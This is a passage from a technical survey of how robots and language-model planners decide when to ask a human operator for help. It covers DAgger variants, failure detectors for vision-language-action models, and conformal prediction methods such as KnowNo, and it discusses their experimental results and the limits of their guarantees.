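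Local generalization is hard to check. In the yard, a quarter to four and four o'clock are close in time and look alike through a camera, but the right route changes between them. The assumption can still hold if the robot describes its situation in a way that puts the two far apart, for instance by including whether a shift is ending. If the description leaves out the time, as the yard robot's does, the distance between them is zero and the robot never asks under this rule. Plaut and colleagues note that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem.

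The mentor also has to answer whenever the robot asks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what a robot can do if nobody is there. At each step it can either follow a policy that works well in familiar situations or do nothing, which is always safe but teaches it nothing. The gain from acting is limited, while the loss has no upper limit but grows only gradually as situations become less familiar.

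They prove that a robot that always acts on its first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. A cautious robot acts only where the situation is familiar enough to limit the damage, and its average shortfall approaches zero as long as its situations keep coming from the same fixed source. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, no strategy can guarantee this, because the robot can't tell whether acting would be beneficial or disastrous. Without anyone to ask, its only safe choice is to keep doing nothing.

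## Deciding when to ask in robots trained from data

The methods described so far calculate with something explicit, such as a set of possible MDPs, a list of features or a family of safety rules. Many robots have nothing of the kind. Their controller is a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, and it learned to do so by copying examples. It contains no collision probability for an operator to correct. The robot can't work out how an answer would change its plan either, so it has to rely on indirect signs that its next action may be wrong. Researchers have mainly used five:

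| Signal | How the robot obtains it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | The score the classifier gives to its chosen action | Situations unlike any example, where the score can still be high |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | The spread of the actions that several separately trained networks propose | Errors the networks share because they learned from the same examples |
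| Novelty of the input | The distance from the current situation to the training examples | Familiar situations in which a small slip does great damage |
| Predicted risk of failure | A learned estimate of the chance that the robot won't complete its task | Harm that doesn't stop the robot from finishing |
| Predicted usefulness of help | A learned estimate of how much better the robot will do after an intervention | Benefits that the training data didn't record, such as an accident avoided |

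All five signals could fail in the factory yard. Suppose the robot's controller learned from recordings of quiet mornings. Just before the shift ends at four o'clock, when nobody is at the gate yet, the camera shows much the same scene as at nine. The end of the shift is a blind spot because the signals stay low and the robot drives on without asking.

### Asking when the classifier is unsure

Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, a paper first published in 2009, taught a simulated car to drive on a busy highway. The car travels at 60 mph among traffic moving at 20 to 40 and can't brake. It can only stay in its lane or move one lane to the left or right. A classifier picks one of these actions and returns a confidence $c$. The car also measures $d$, the distance between its present state and the most similar state among its examples.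 It acts by itself only if

$$c > \tau_{\text{conf}} \quad \text{and} \quad d < \tau_{\text{dist}}$$

Otherwise it pauses and asks its teacher what to do.

The confidence test is meant for ambiguous states, where the teacher chose different actions in situations that look alike. The distance test is for unfamiliar states. The confidence test can't replace it, because if the examples form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the middle, where there are no examples.

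The method sets both thresholds from the data. The distance threshold is three times the average distance from an example to its nearest neighbor. Each boundary between actions has its own confidence threshold, which is the average confidence of the classifier's wrong answers on held-out examples. Every answer from the teacher becomes a new example, and the car retrains its classifier after every ten. The car asks less often as it meets fewer states unlike its examples.

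Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of collecting examples, each starting from the same 300:

| How the car got its examples | Total examples | Time spent in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose what to demonstrate | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car asked, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car asked, with adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
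| Car asked and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

With adjustable thresholds, the car needed far fewer examples than the teacher would have chosen to give. But it stopped asking while it was still hitting other cars, usually by merging too close to them, so a fall in the number of questions is poor evidence that a robot has become safe. The car was confident in these errors, and only a teacher who watched and corrected it could remove them. The car had 278 collisions during training when the teacher only corrected it, compared with 188 when it could also ask.

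These results come from a single teacher, one of the researchers, and the simulator stopped the traffic whenever the car asked. More answers don't always raise the car's confidence. If a teacher sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the examples conflict, so the car's confidence stays low and it keeps asking about a choice that doesn't matter. Chernova and Veloso later extended the method to represent such choices explicitly.

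### Training on the robot's own mistakes

A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to recover. When a robot trained on them makes a small error, it enters a state the examples don't cover, and its next error is likely to be larger. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, addresses this by letting the robot do some of the driving. An expert says what they would have done in each state the robot reaches, the robot adds these answers to its examples and retrains, and the cycle repeats.

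Labelling every state soon exhausts a person, and people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, therefore added a second network, which predicts whether the controller is about to depart from what the expert would do. Their method, SafeDAgger, gives the expert control when the network predicts that

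$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2 > \tau$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the controller's steering angle, $\pi^*(s)$ the expert's, and $\tau$ a threshold. Only the states that the network flags go into the training set, so each round of training concentrates on the difficult cases.

In a racing simulator, a controller trained only on recordings completed all its laps when SafeDAgger could call on the expert, which drove about 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. Over three rounds of retraining, SafeDAgger called on the expert for a steadily smaller share of the time, and by the end the controller could complete all its laps without the expert. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car, so the experiment didn't test how well a person would cope with taking over.

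The same difference from the expert's action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. A robot arm can stray by several centimeters in open space, but not when it is holding a fork near somebody's mouth. A single threshold will therefore be too strict in open space or too lax near the mouth.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a measure of doubt. They train several networks on the same task and let the robot act only if its average proposed action $\bar{a}$ is close to the expert's action $a^*$ and the networks agree with each other:

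$$\lVert \bar{a} - a^* \rVert^2 \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the networks' proposals, and $\tau$ and $\chi$ are thresholds. On a simulated pendulum, they tested the two conditions separately, with thresholds set so that each let the robot act in the same share of states. The doubt condition kept the robot close to states it had examples for. The other condition also let it act in scattered and often dangerous states where it agreed with the expert by chance. Without an expert at the controls, a robot can apply only the doubt test.

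Menda and colleagues assume that experts avoid danger, which would make unfamiliar states the risky ones. They acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to danger. The robot may have many examples of such a place, and its networks may output similar actions there, even though the robot has hardly any room for error.

### Adding a forecast of failure

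Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, try to catch bottlenecks by having the robot estimate how likely it is to fail. They keep the disagreement among networks as their measure of novelty and train another network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on by itself. Risk is $1 - Q(s,a)$. The robot hands control to the operator if

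$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad \text{or} \quad \text{Risk}(s, \pi_r(s)) > \beta_h$$

and takes it back when

$$\lVert \pi_r(s) - \pi_h(s) \rVert^2 < \delta_r \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Risk}(s, \pi_r(s)) < \beta_r$$

where $\pi_r(s)$ is the robot's action and $\pi_h(s)$ the operator's. Setting $\beta_r$ below $\beta_h$ prevents the robot from taking over at the first slight improvement and asking again a moment later. After each attempt, the robot retrains its controller on everything the operator has done and updates its risk estimate to match.

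The designer chooses a budget, such as asking in 1% of time steps, and the robot uses it to set $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$. The robot ranks the states it has visited by risk and sets $\beta_h$ so that the riskiest 1% exceed it and would trigger a question. It sets $\delta_h$ for novelty in the same way. Since each threshold is set using the whole budget, the robot can ask at nearly twice the intended rate. In one test with a 1% budget, the robot asked in 1.15% of steps because of novelty and 0.79% because of risk.

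This makes the operator's workload predictable, but a budget reflects how much time the operator has, not how dangerous the job is. A robot that is in trouble 5% of the time and one that is in trouble 0.1% of the time would start out asking about equally often. "Risk" here also covers only the risk of not finishing, so an attempt in which the robot knocked over a glass and then reached its goal would count as a success.

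Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it onto a cylinder. After training, the arm succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in 57 when a person had watched throughout training and chosen when to step in, and in 24 after training with SafeDAgger. Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger's rule reduced its successes from 73 to 49. When the arm could also ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 without the risk signal and 12 without the novelty signal.

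During training, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the operator less often than SafeDAgger, 0.88 times per successful attempt compared with 3.89. But the operator had to take more actions per attempt with ThriftyDAgger, 43.6 compared with 19.8. Hoque and colleagues define burden as the time lost in switching plus the time spent helping. By that definition, ThriftyDAgger is easier on the operator only if each switch takes more than about eight time steps.

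Switching did seem to hurt performance when ten people each supervised three simulated arms while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the arms completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, an earlier method from the same group, the figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs.

### Detecting failure in general-purpose robots

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. One VLA can attempt many tasks, and almost every instruction is new in some way. The robot will often succeed anyway, so novelty is a less useful signal for when to ask. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed 80% to 90% of the time on tasks they have trained on and 30% to 60% on new ones.

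*SAFE* trains a small network to predict failure from the VLA's internal activations, using recordings of successful and failed attempts at several tasks. It compares this network with other signals by the probability that a failed attempt receives a higher warning score than a successful one, which would be 50% for random guessing. On new tasks in simulation, the network reached 78%, and the best measure based on distance from earlier attempts reached 74%. The results for measures of the VLA's own confidence, which apply to only two of the VLAs tested, were between 54% and 62%.

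A warning also has to come early enough. In two examples on a real arm, *SAFE* raised the alarm after the controller had frozen or the object had already slipped from the gripper. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that detectors are often late because their training data includes what happens after a failure, so they learn to recognize attempts that have already failed. The paper's detector, VLA-TuG, is trained only on the part of a failed attempt before the mistake. On new tasks, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best competing learned detector. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp. Podolinsky and colleagues use this prediction to choose an automatic correction, but a robot could also use it to ask the operator a more specific question.

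*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold to limit false alarms, a guarantee that a detector would also satisfy if it never raised an alarm. VLA-TuG looks for a threshold that satisfies two conditions at once:

$$P\big(\text{FPR} \le \alpha \;\text{ and }\; \text{TPR}_{\text{early}} \ge \beta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

FPR is the share of successful attempts that trigger an alarm, and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures that trigger one in time. The designer chooses the limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the accepted chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. When the method found such a threshold, both conditions held every time on familiar tasks, compared with 57% to 71% of the time for other detectors. On new tasks, where VLAs fail most, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for other detectors.

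Even when it holds, many calls may be unnecessary. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 attempts, and its detector catches 80% of failures in time and raises false alarms in 10% of successes. The operator will receive 17 calls, 9 of them about attempts that would have succeeded.

Collecting failed attempts to train on can be expensive and dangerous. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a detector that combines two signals and needs only successful examples. The first signal is how far the VLA's internal activations are from those in its training data. The second comes from comparing the VLA's successive predictions. A VLA predicts a series of movements, carries out the first few and then predicts again. If the new predictions keep contradicting the unused parts of the old ones, the detector raises an alarm.

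Which signal works better depends on the task. With one VLA, the consistency signal scored 0.95 out of 1 on a real task with blocks and 0.62 on one with a drawer, while the novelty signal scored 0.73 and 0.69. Combining the signals scored 0.81 and 0.68, which was not the best result on either task, but the designer does not have to guess which signal to use. Neither signal is likely to flag a robot that smoothly carries out the wrong instruction in a familiar kitchen.

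### Learning when help is useful

The signals discussed so far say that the robot may be in trouble, but not whether a person could do anything about it. A robot can learn this from the results of asking. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, took a network that could already navigate indoors, left it unchanged, and trained a small second policy to decide at each step whether the robot or a person should steer. The policy earns rewards for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, and pays a penalty each time it asks:

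$$\lambda_h\,(1 - c_t)\,\frac{h_t}{h_t + a_t}$$

In this formula, $h_t$ and $a_t$ are the numbers of steps the person and the robot have taken so far, and $c_t$ is the difference between the policy's probabilities of asking and of carrying on. The penalty for asking is therefore larger when the person has already taken many of the steps, and smaller when the policy clearly favors one option. The weight $\lambda_h$ sets how much interruptions matter overall.

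The tests took place in simulated homes, with a program that always knew the shortest path standing in for the person. The robot reached its goal 52% of the time by itself. With the penalty $\lambda_h$ at 0.5, it succeeded 91% of the time and the program took 30% of the steps. Removing the penalty raised success only to 96%, with the program taking 71% of the steps, while doubling it reduced success to 62% and the program's share to 13%.

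Igbinedion and Karaman also tested the policy with one real person, who used a joystick to steer the robot through a simulated university basement and knew the place well. The robot reached its goal on 13 of 14 routes with the person taking 23% of the steps, and on 1 of 14 by itself. This shows that a capable person can make up for a weak controller. But the experiment didn't compare the policy with asking at random or by a simple rule, so it doesn't show how much the learned timing contributed.

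Jiang and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of when a robot should ask for help. They trained a policy on records of 134 simulated missions in which a robot explored tunnels and an operator could send it a waypoint, a spot on the map to head for. The policy uses the robot's recent movements, the area it has explored, a map of nearby obstacles and the time since its last alert to decide whether to alert the operator or let the robot carry on. It earns 1 for a step that adds to the explored area and loses 1 otherwise. If an alert leads to an intervention and the explored area then grows by $\Delta$, the reward is

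$$1 + \frac{10}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

which is always more than 6. An alert costs 1 if the intervention brings no progress, or if nobody responds and the robot gets moving anyway. If nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, the alert earns 1, because it was justified. The policy learned entirely from the records, using a method that lowers the estimated value of choices the records rarely contain.

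As auxiliary tasks, the network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. It learns the first prediction from periods when no operator's waypoint was guiding the robot. Neither prediction triggers alerts directly, but both shape the internal representation the network uses to decide when to alert the operator. In simulation, removing both predictions reduced the explored area from 232 to 220 square meters with expert-like operators and from 217 to 199 with novice-like ones. Without them, the network did slightly worse than a simpler learner that considered only the immediate reward of each alert.

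A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have freed itself without help. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more on average when it received help.

The researchers based their simulated operators on 27 people from an earlier experiment, described in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026). Novices stepped in sooner than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to correct itself. Five participants counted as experienced, 11 as intermediate and 11 as novices. The researchers assigned each intermediate participant to the expert or novice group based on performance, then trained a separate model on each group.

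The main test used a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, to explore an outdoor site. Twenty people each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions, in random order, while also checking objects it had detected. In one session the robot gave no alerts. In another it followed a simple threshold rule and alerted the operator if it had moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In the remaining session it used the learned policy.

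| | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more area than with threshold alerts and interrupted its operator about a third less often. The differences in area and workload were statistically significant against both other conditions, and so was the drop in alerts, but the differences in recovery time and trust were not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted threshold alerts slightly more because the alerts matched what they could see, such as a stopped robot. More than a third of the learned policy's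 alerts still led to no intervention or no progress.

The policy trained only in simulation, so its success on a real robot is encouraging. But the participants were mostly novices, and the test covered only one site and one kind of task. The policy also stays fixed after training, so unlike in the DAgger methods, the operator's answers don't make the robot more capable.

The study measured exploration, and neither its reward nor its results include collisions or damage. Training therefore gives the policy no incentive to alert the operator before a dangerous move that would let the robot explore new areas. To use the same method to prevent accidents, a designer would need a reward that penalizes them and training data that includes accidents or near misses.

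## Asking when a language model plans the robot's actions

Many robots have a language model that plans above the controller. It takes the instruction and a description of the scene, chooses a next step such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and passes it to the controller. A controller that turns images straight into movements produces nothing the operator can read, but the planner's steps are in words. The robot can therefore show the operator possible next steps, though it still needs a rule for when to do so.

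### From an instruction to a list of options

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a rule in a system called KnowNo, which several later systems build on. In the paper's example, somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model receives a list of the objects and proposes four possible next steps. The system labels these A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick the correct option and reads the probability the model gives each letter.

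Scoring a single letter for each step, instead of its full description, removes a bias toward short descriptions. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long description of a step scores lower than a short one even if both are equally sensible.

In the example, the model gives a probability of 44% to microwaving the plastic bowl, 41% to microwaving the metal one, 8% to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 3% to throwing the metal one away. The designer could tell the robot to ask whenever the top probability is below 80%, but a model that gives an option 80% is not necessarily right 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E and against A and B. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured how well the probability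 of the top option ranked plans by their actual success. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, the probability scored 0.34 for kitchen tasks and 0.30 for rearranging objects on a table.

### Setting the threshold from examples

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues have developed since the late 1990s, sets the threshold by checking how the model did on cases with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents the standard recipe, which takes only a few lines of code.

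Suppose the designer collects 99 calibration examples, each with a scene, an instruction and the option the person really wanted (the numbers are invented, except for the bowls). The score of an example is one minus the probability $\hat{f}$ that the model gave to the correct option $y_i$ in situation $x_i$:

$$s_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

A score of 0.1 means that the model strongly favored the right option, and a score of 0.9 means that it almost dismissed it. The designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

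$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the designer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 examples and a 90% target, this is 100 × 0.9, so the designer takes the 90th smallest score. Call it $\hat{q}$ and suppose it is 0.79. In a new situation, the robot forms a prediction set, a list of every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.79 = 0.21:

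$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat{f}(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

For "put the bowl in the microwave", the plastic bowl (0.44) and the metal bowl (0.41) both pass the threshold, so the set has two members and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had been "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", the model might have given 0.91 to the plastic bowl and at most 0.04 to anything else. The set would then have one member, and the robot would act without asking.

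The reasoning behind the 90th score is short. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked together. In 90 of those places it is no larger than $\hat{q}$, and the right option is then in the set. Therefore

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

This probability is called the coverage of the sets. The argument holds even if the model is poor. Such a model gives low probabilities to correct options, which lowers the threshold and enlarges the sets, so the robot compensates by asking more often.

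The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, but the designer has only one. With 99 examples, a set's actual coverage varies with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky designer could end up with 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. To be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage with 400 examples, a designer has to calibrate for about 89%.

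### KnowNo's experiments

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved colored blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). With a target success rate of 85% and 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Methods that asked the language model whether it was certain were further from the target and gave the designer no way to choose a success rate.

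Two tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen carried out instructions such as the one about the bowls. The main comparison was with a rule that uses the same probabilities without calibration. It adds options to the set until their probabilities sum to a chosen level, which Ren and colleagues tuned so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

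| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Decisions on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting food, cumulative rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen, cumulative rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

KnowNo achieved the same result with fewer questions, but the sorting arm still asked at least once in 92% of its jobs. The comparison also shows how misleading raw probabilities are. The cumulative rule needed a target of 58% to match KnowNo on the sorting task, and when Ren and colleagues set it to KnowNo's target of 75%, it asked on 87% of steps.

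When GPT-3.5 replaced Google's PaLM-2L as the planner in the kitchen, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. Both models are more than three years old, and a better planner would produce shorter sets for the same target.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because a robot can choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping the bowl. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren and colleagues assume that the text lists every relevant object, that the controller can carry out whatever the planner chooses, and that the person answers faithfully. If these assumptions hold, a task can fail only when the right option is missing from the set.

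If a set of two or more options lacks the right one, the operator can notice and stop the robot, but if the only option in a set is wrong, the robot acts on it without anyone checking. A 90% target therefore ensures that the robot acts alone and wrongly in at most 10% of all decisions, though the robot may be wrong in more than 10% of the decisions it makes alone.

The difference can be large. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions between two options, with a 90% target. In 800 cases both options are in the set and it asks. In the other 200 it acts. A set that contains both options can't miss the right one, so all 100 of the misses that the target allows can fall among the 200, and the robot is then wrong half the time when it acts alone. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove the general formula for two options:

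$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one option in the set}) = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{one option in the set})}$$

With more than two options, the right-hand side becomes an upper limit, because some misses are then in sets that the robot asks about. The formula needs a small correction if the designer calibrates once and never updates. It is useful because the designer can estimate the right-hand side without knowing any right answers, by counting the empty sets and the sets with one member.

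KnowNo's kitchen robot acted without asking in 33% of cases, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If every wrong plan came from a case where it acted without asking, it was wrong in 39% of those cases, about the same error rate as the robot that never asked. The real figure is probably lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

*DROM* (2026) describes a system that matches spoken requests to a robot arm's skills. A small, fast model handles a request when the prediction set has one member, and passes all others to a large language model instead of a person. Out of 750 test requests, the small model handled 230 and got 31 wrong. These figures give an error rate of 4% across all requests but 13% among those the small model handled. Some errors arose because the right answer wasn't among the options. Of the requests that needed several skills in a row, 20% produced a set with a single skill,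 and the system treated them as certain.

Coverage is also an average over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population split into groups of 90% and 10%, with sets that are always right for the large group and always wrong for the small one. Coverage is still 90%, as the method guarantees. If a tenth of the yard robot's crossings happened at the end of a shift, it could choose the wrong route every time on those crossings and still meet a 90% target.

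Designers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for each group, which requires enough examples of each. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents methods whose guarantees fall between one that holds only on average and one that holds for every individual situation, which is impossible in general. Someone still has to specify which groups matter, and the robot must be able to tell them apart.

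Finally, basic conformal prediction counts all errors equally. Fetching the wrong soda and putting metal in the microwave each count as one error, so the robot may interrupt its operator to ask about drinks, yet make one of its permitted errors on something dangerous. Expected myopic gain would weigh these two mistakes differently, but only if someone had specified how bad each one is. Angelopoulos and Bates describe extensions, known as risk control, for when some mistakes are worse than others.

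### Plans with several steps

A robot that is reliable at each step may not be reliable over a whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and at each step the set includes the right option 90% of the time. The share of tasks with no misses is 90% if the misses at both steps always fall in the same tasks, but only 80% if they never do. With ten steps and independent misses, only 35% of tasks have no misses.

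Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point about software agents in general. They tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

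There is a second difficulty. What the robot sees at step two depends on what it did at step one, so the steps are not independent draws from one source, and the ranking argument fails. Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole task as a single calibration example. Its score comes from its weakest step, the one at which the model gave the right option the lowest probability:

$$s = 1 - \min_t \hat{f}(x_t)_{y_t}$$

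The designer finds $\hat{q}$ from these scores as before, and the robot applies the same threshold at every step. If the right option passes at the weakest step, it passes at all the others, so the right option is in the set at every step in at least $1-\varepsilon$ of tasks.

This makes the robot ask more, because a longer task has more steps that could go badly. The threshold therefore falls, and the sets grow even at easy steps. The calibration tasks also have to be similar in length to the real ones, and every step in them follows a correct earlier step. The guarantee therefore relies on the operator to choose a correct action whenever the robot asks.

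### An unclear instruction or an incapable robot

KnowNo assumes that the controller can carry out every option, so it treats all doubt as doubt about what the person wants. But asking which hole a block should go into doesn't help if the robot can't get the block into either. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption and gives the robot different ways to respond to an ambiguous instruction and to its own inability to do the task.

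Their controller proposes ten possible movements. A learned model predicts what the cameras would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". After merging descriptions that mean the same, the system adds "none of the above" and has the vision-language model assign probabilities to the options. The prediction set then determines the response:

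| What is in the set | What it suggests | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome | The instruction is clear and the controller can do it | Acts |
| Two or more options | The instruction could mean several things | Asks in words, adds the answer to the instruction and checks again |
| Only "none of the above" | No proposed movement does what the person wants | Asks the person to take the controls, and learns from the correction |

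A model that picks directly from the list tends to be overconfident, particularly when all the proposed movements are alike. Suppose the instruction is to put the block in the hole on the side of the person's dominant hand, and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. The model will probably choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the person is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $\mathcal{L}$, with a probability for each, and then judge the options under each intention:

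$$P(y \mid \mathcal{L}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \mathcal{L})$$

If the model assigns a 20% probability to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" now gets a probability of roughly 20%, because no proposed movement would suit a left-handed person.

Yuan and colleagues also changed what counts as a correct set. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo needs the set to contain at least one of them, so a robot told to "move the cup to a bin" may pick a bin without asking. Yuan and colleagues require the set to contain every option that fits the instruction, so their robot asks which bin. Asking is better when the person has a preference they didn't mention, but it is a nuisance when they don't care.

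They calibrated the system on 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In one test, a real arm had to put a cup into a bin for clean items or a bin for dirty ones. These are the results for 20 ambiguous instructions:

| System | Succeeded | Acted and failed | Rightly called for help | Called for help unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated model chooses the movement | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
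| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Calibrated, with questions, after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Calibration and questions reduced the number of trials in which the robot acted and failed from eight in 20 to two. Learning from corrections then raised the success rate, but failed actions rose to four because the robot no longer called for help at all. The difference between two and four could easily be chance, but the success rate alone doesn't reveal it, and failed actions are what a safety-minded operator most wants to avoid.

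The distinction also saves physical work. Yuan and colleagues compared their system with EnsembleDAgger, which asks when several networks disagree, and with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over at will. On the cup task, a person had to intervene in 6% of steps with their system, 16% with EnsembleDAgger and 10% with HG-DAgger. On a harder task with a block, the shares were 5%, 26% and 6%. These figures favor the new system because they count a question in words as a single step of intervention, although reading and answering a question takes longer than one step of an arm's movement.

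The test conditions were also favorable because the instructions came from the same list as those used for calibration. The method also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the learned model wrongly predicts that the block will slide into the hole, the set can have only one member, and the robot will then act without asking.

Yin and colleagues separate the sources of doubt in another way. Their system, CURE, estimates how ambiguous the instruction is ($A_{\text{amb}}$, from 0 to 1), how unfamiliar the task is ($A_{\text{sim}}$) and the chance $p$ that the plan will succeed, and combines them into one measure of uncertainty:

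$$U = 1 - \alpha_1 (1 - \alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\, p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}$$

The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are adjustable. CURE's ranking of plans scored 0.45 in the kitchen tests and 0.64 in the tabletop tests, compared with 0.34 and 0.30 for the probability of the top option. Asking a language model only whether the instruction was ambiguous scored 0.43 in the kitchen tests, which suggests that ambiguity caused much of the difficulty there.

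CURE has to learn from recorded successes and failures on the same kind of task, and Yin and colleagues have not calibrated its output, so it comes with no guarantee. But conformal prediction works with any measure of uncertainty, so a designer could use a better measure to get smaller prediction sets at the same coverage.

### Training the planner to need less help

Language models normally learn to give the right answer, and nobody considers prediction sets until afterwards. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, include the sets in the training. To the usual penalty for giving the right action a low probability, they add a second penalty, averaged over the training examples:

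$$\psi \cdot \max(p_{\text{rival}} - \delta,\; 0)$$

Here $\delta$ is the threshold for entering the set, $p_{\text{rival}}$ is the probability of the strongest wrong action, and $\psi$ is close to 1 if the right action is in the set and close to 0 if it isn't. The extra penalty therefore applies only when the set contains both the right action and a wrong one. Until then, training mainly teaches the model to find the right action. Because the threshold depends on the model, the training procedure keeps recalculating it from calibration examples.

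Wang and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B, a small language model, to carry out missions in a grid world, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. The model chose from six actions at each step. They used 4,000 missions for training, 400 for calibration and 400 for testing, and set a target of 95%.

| Planner | Steps on which it asked | Missions with no question | Missions with a correct plan |
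|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |

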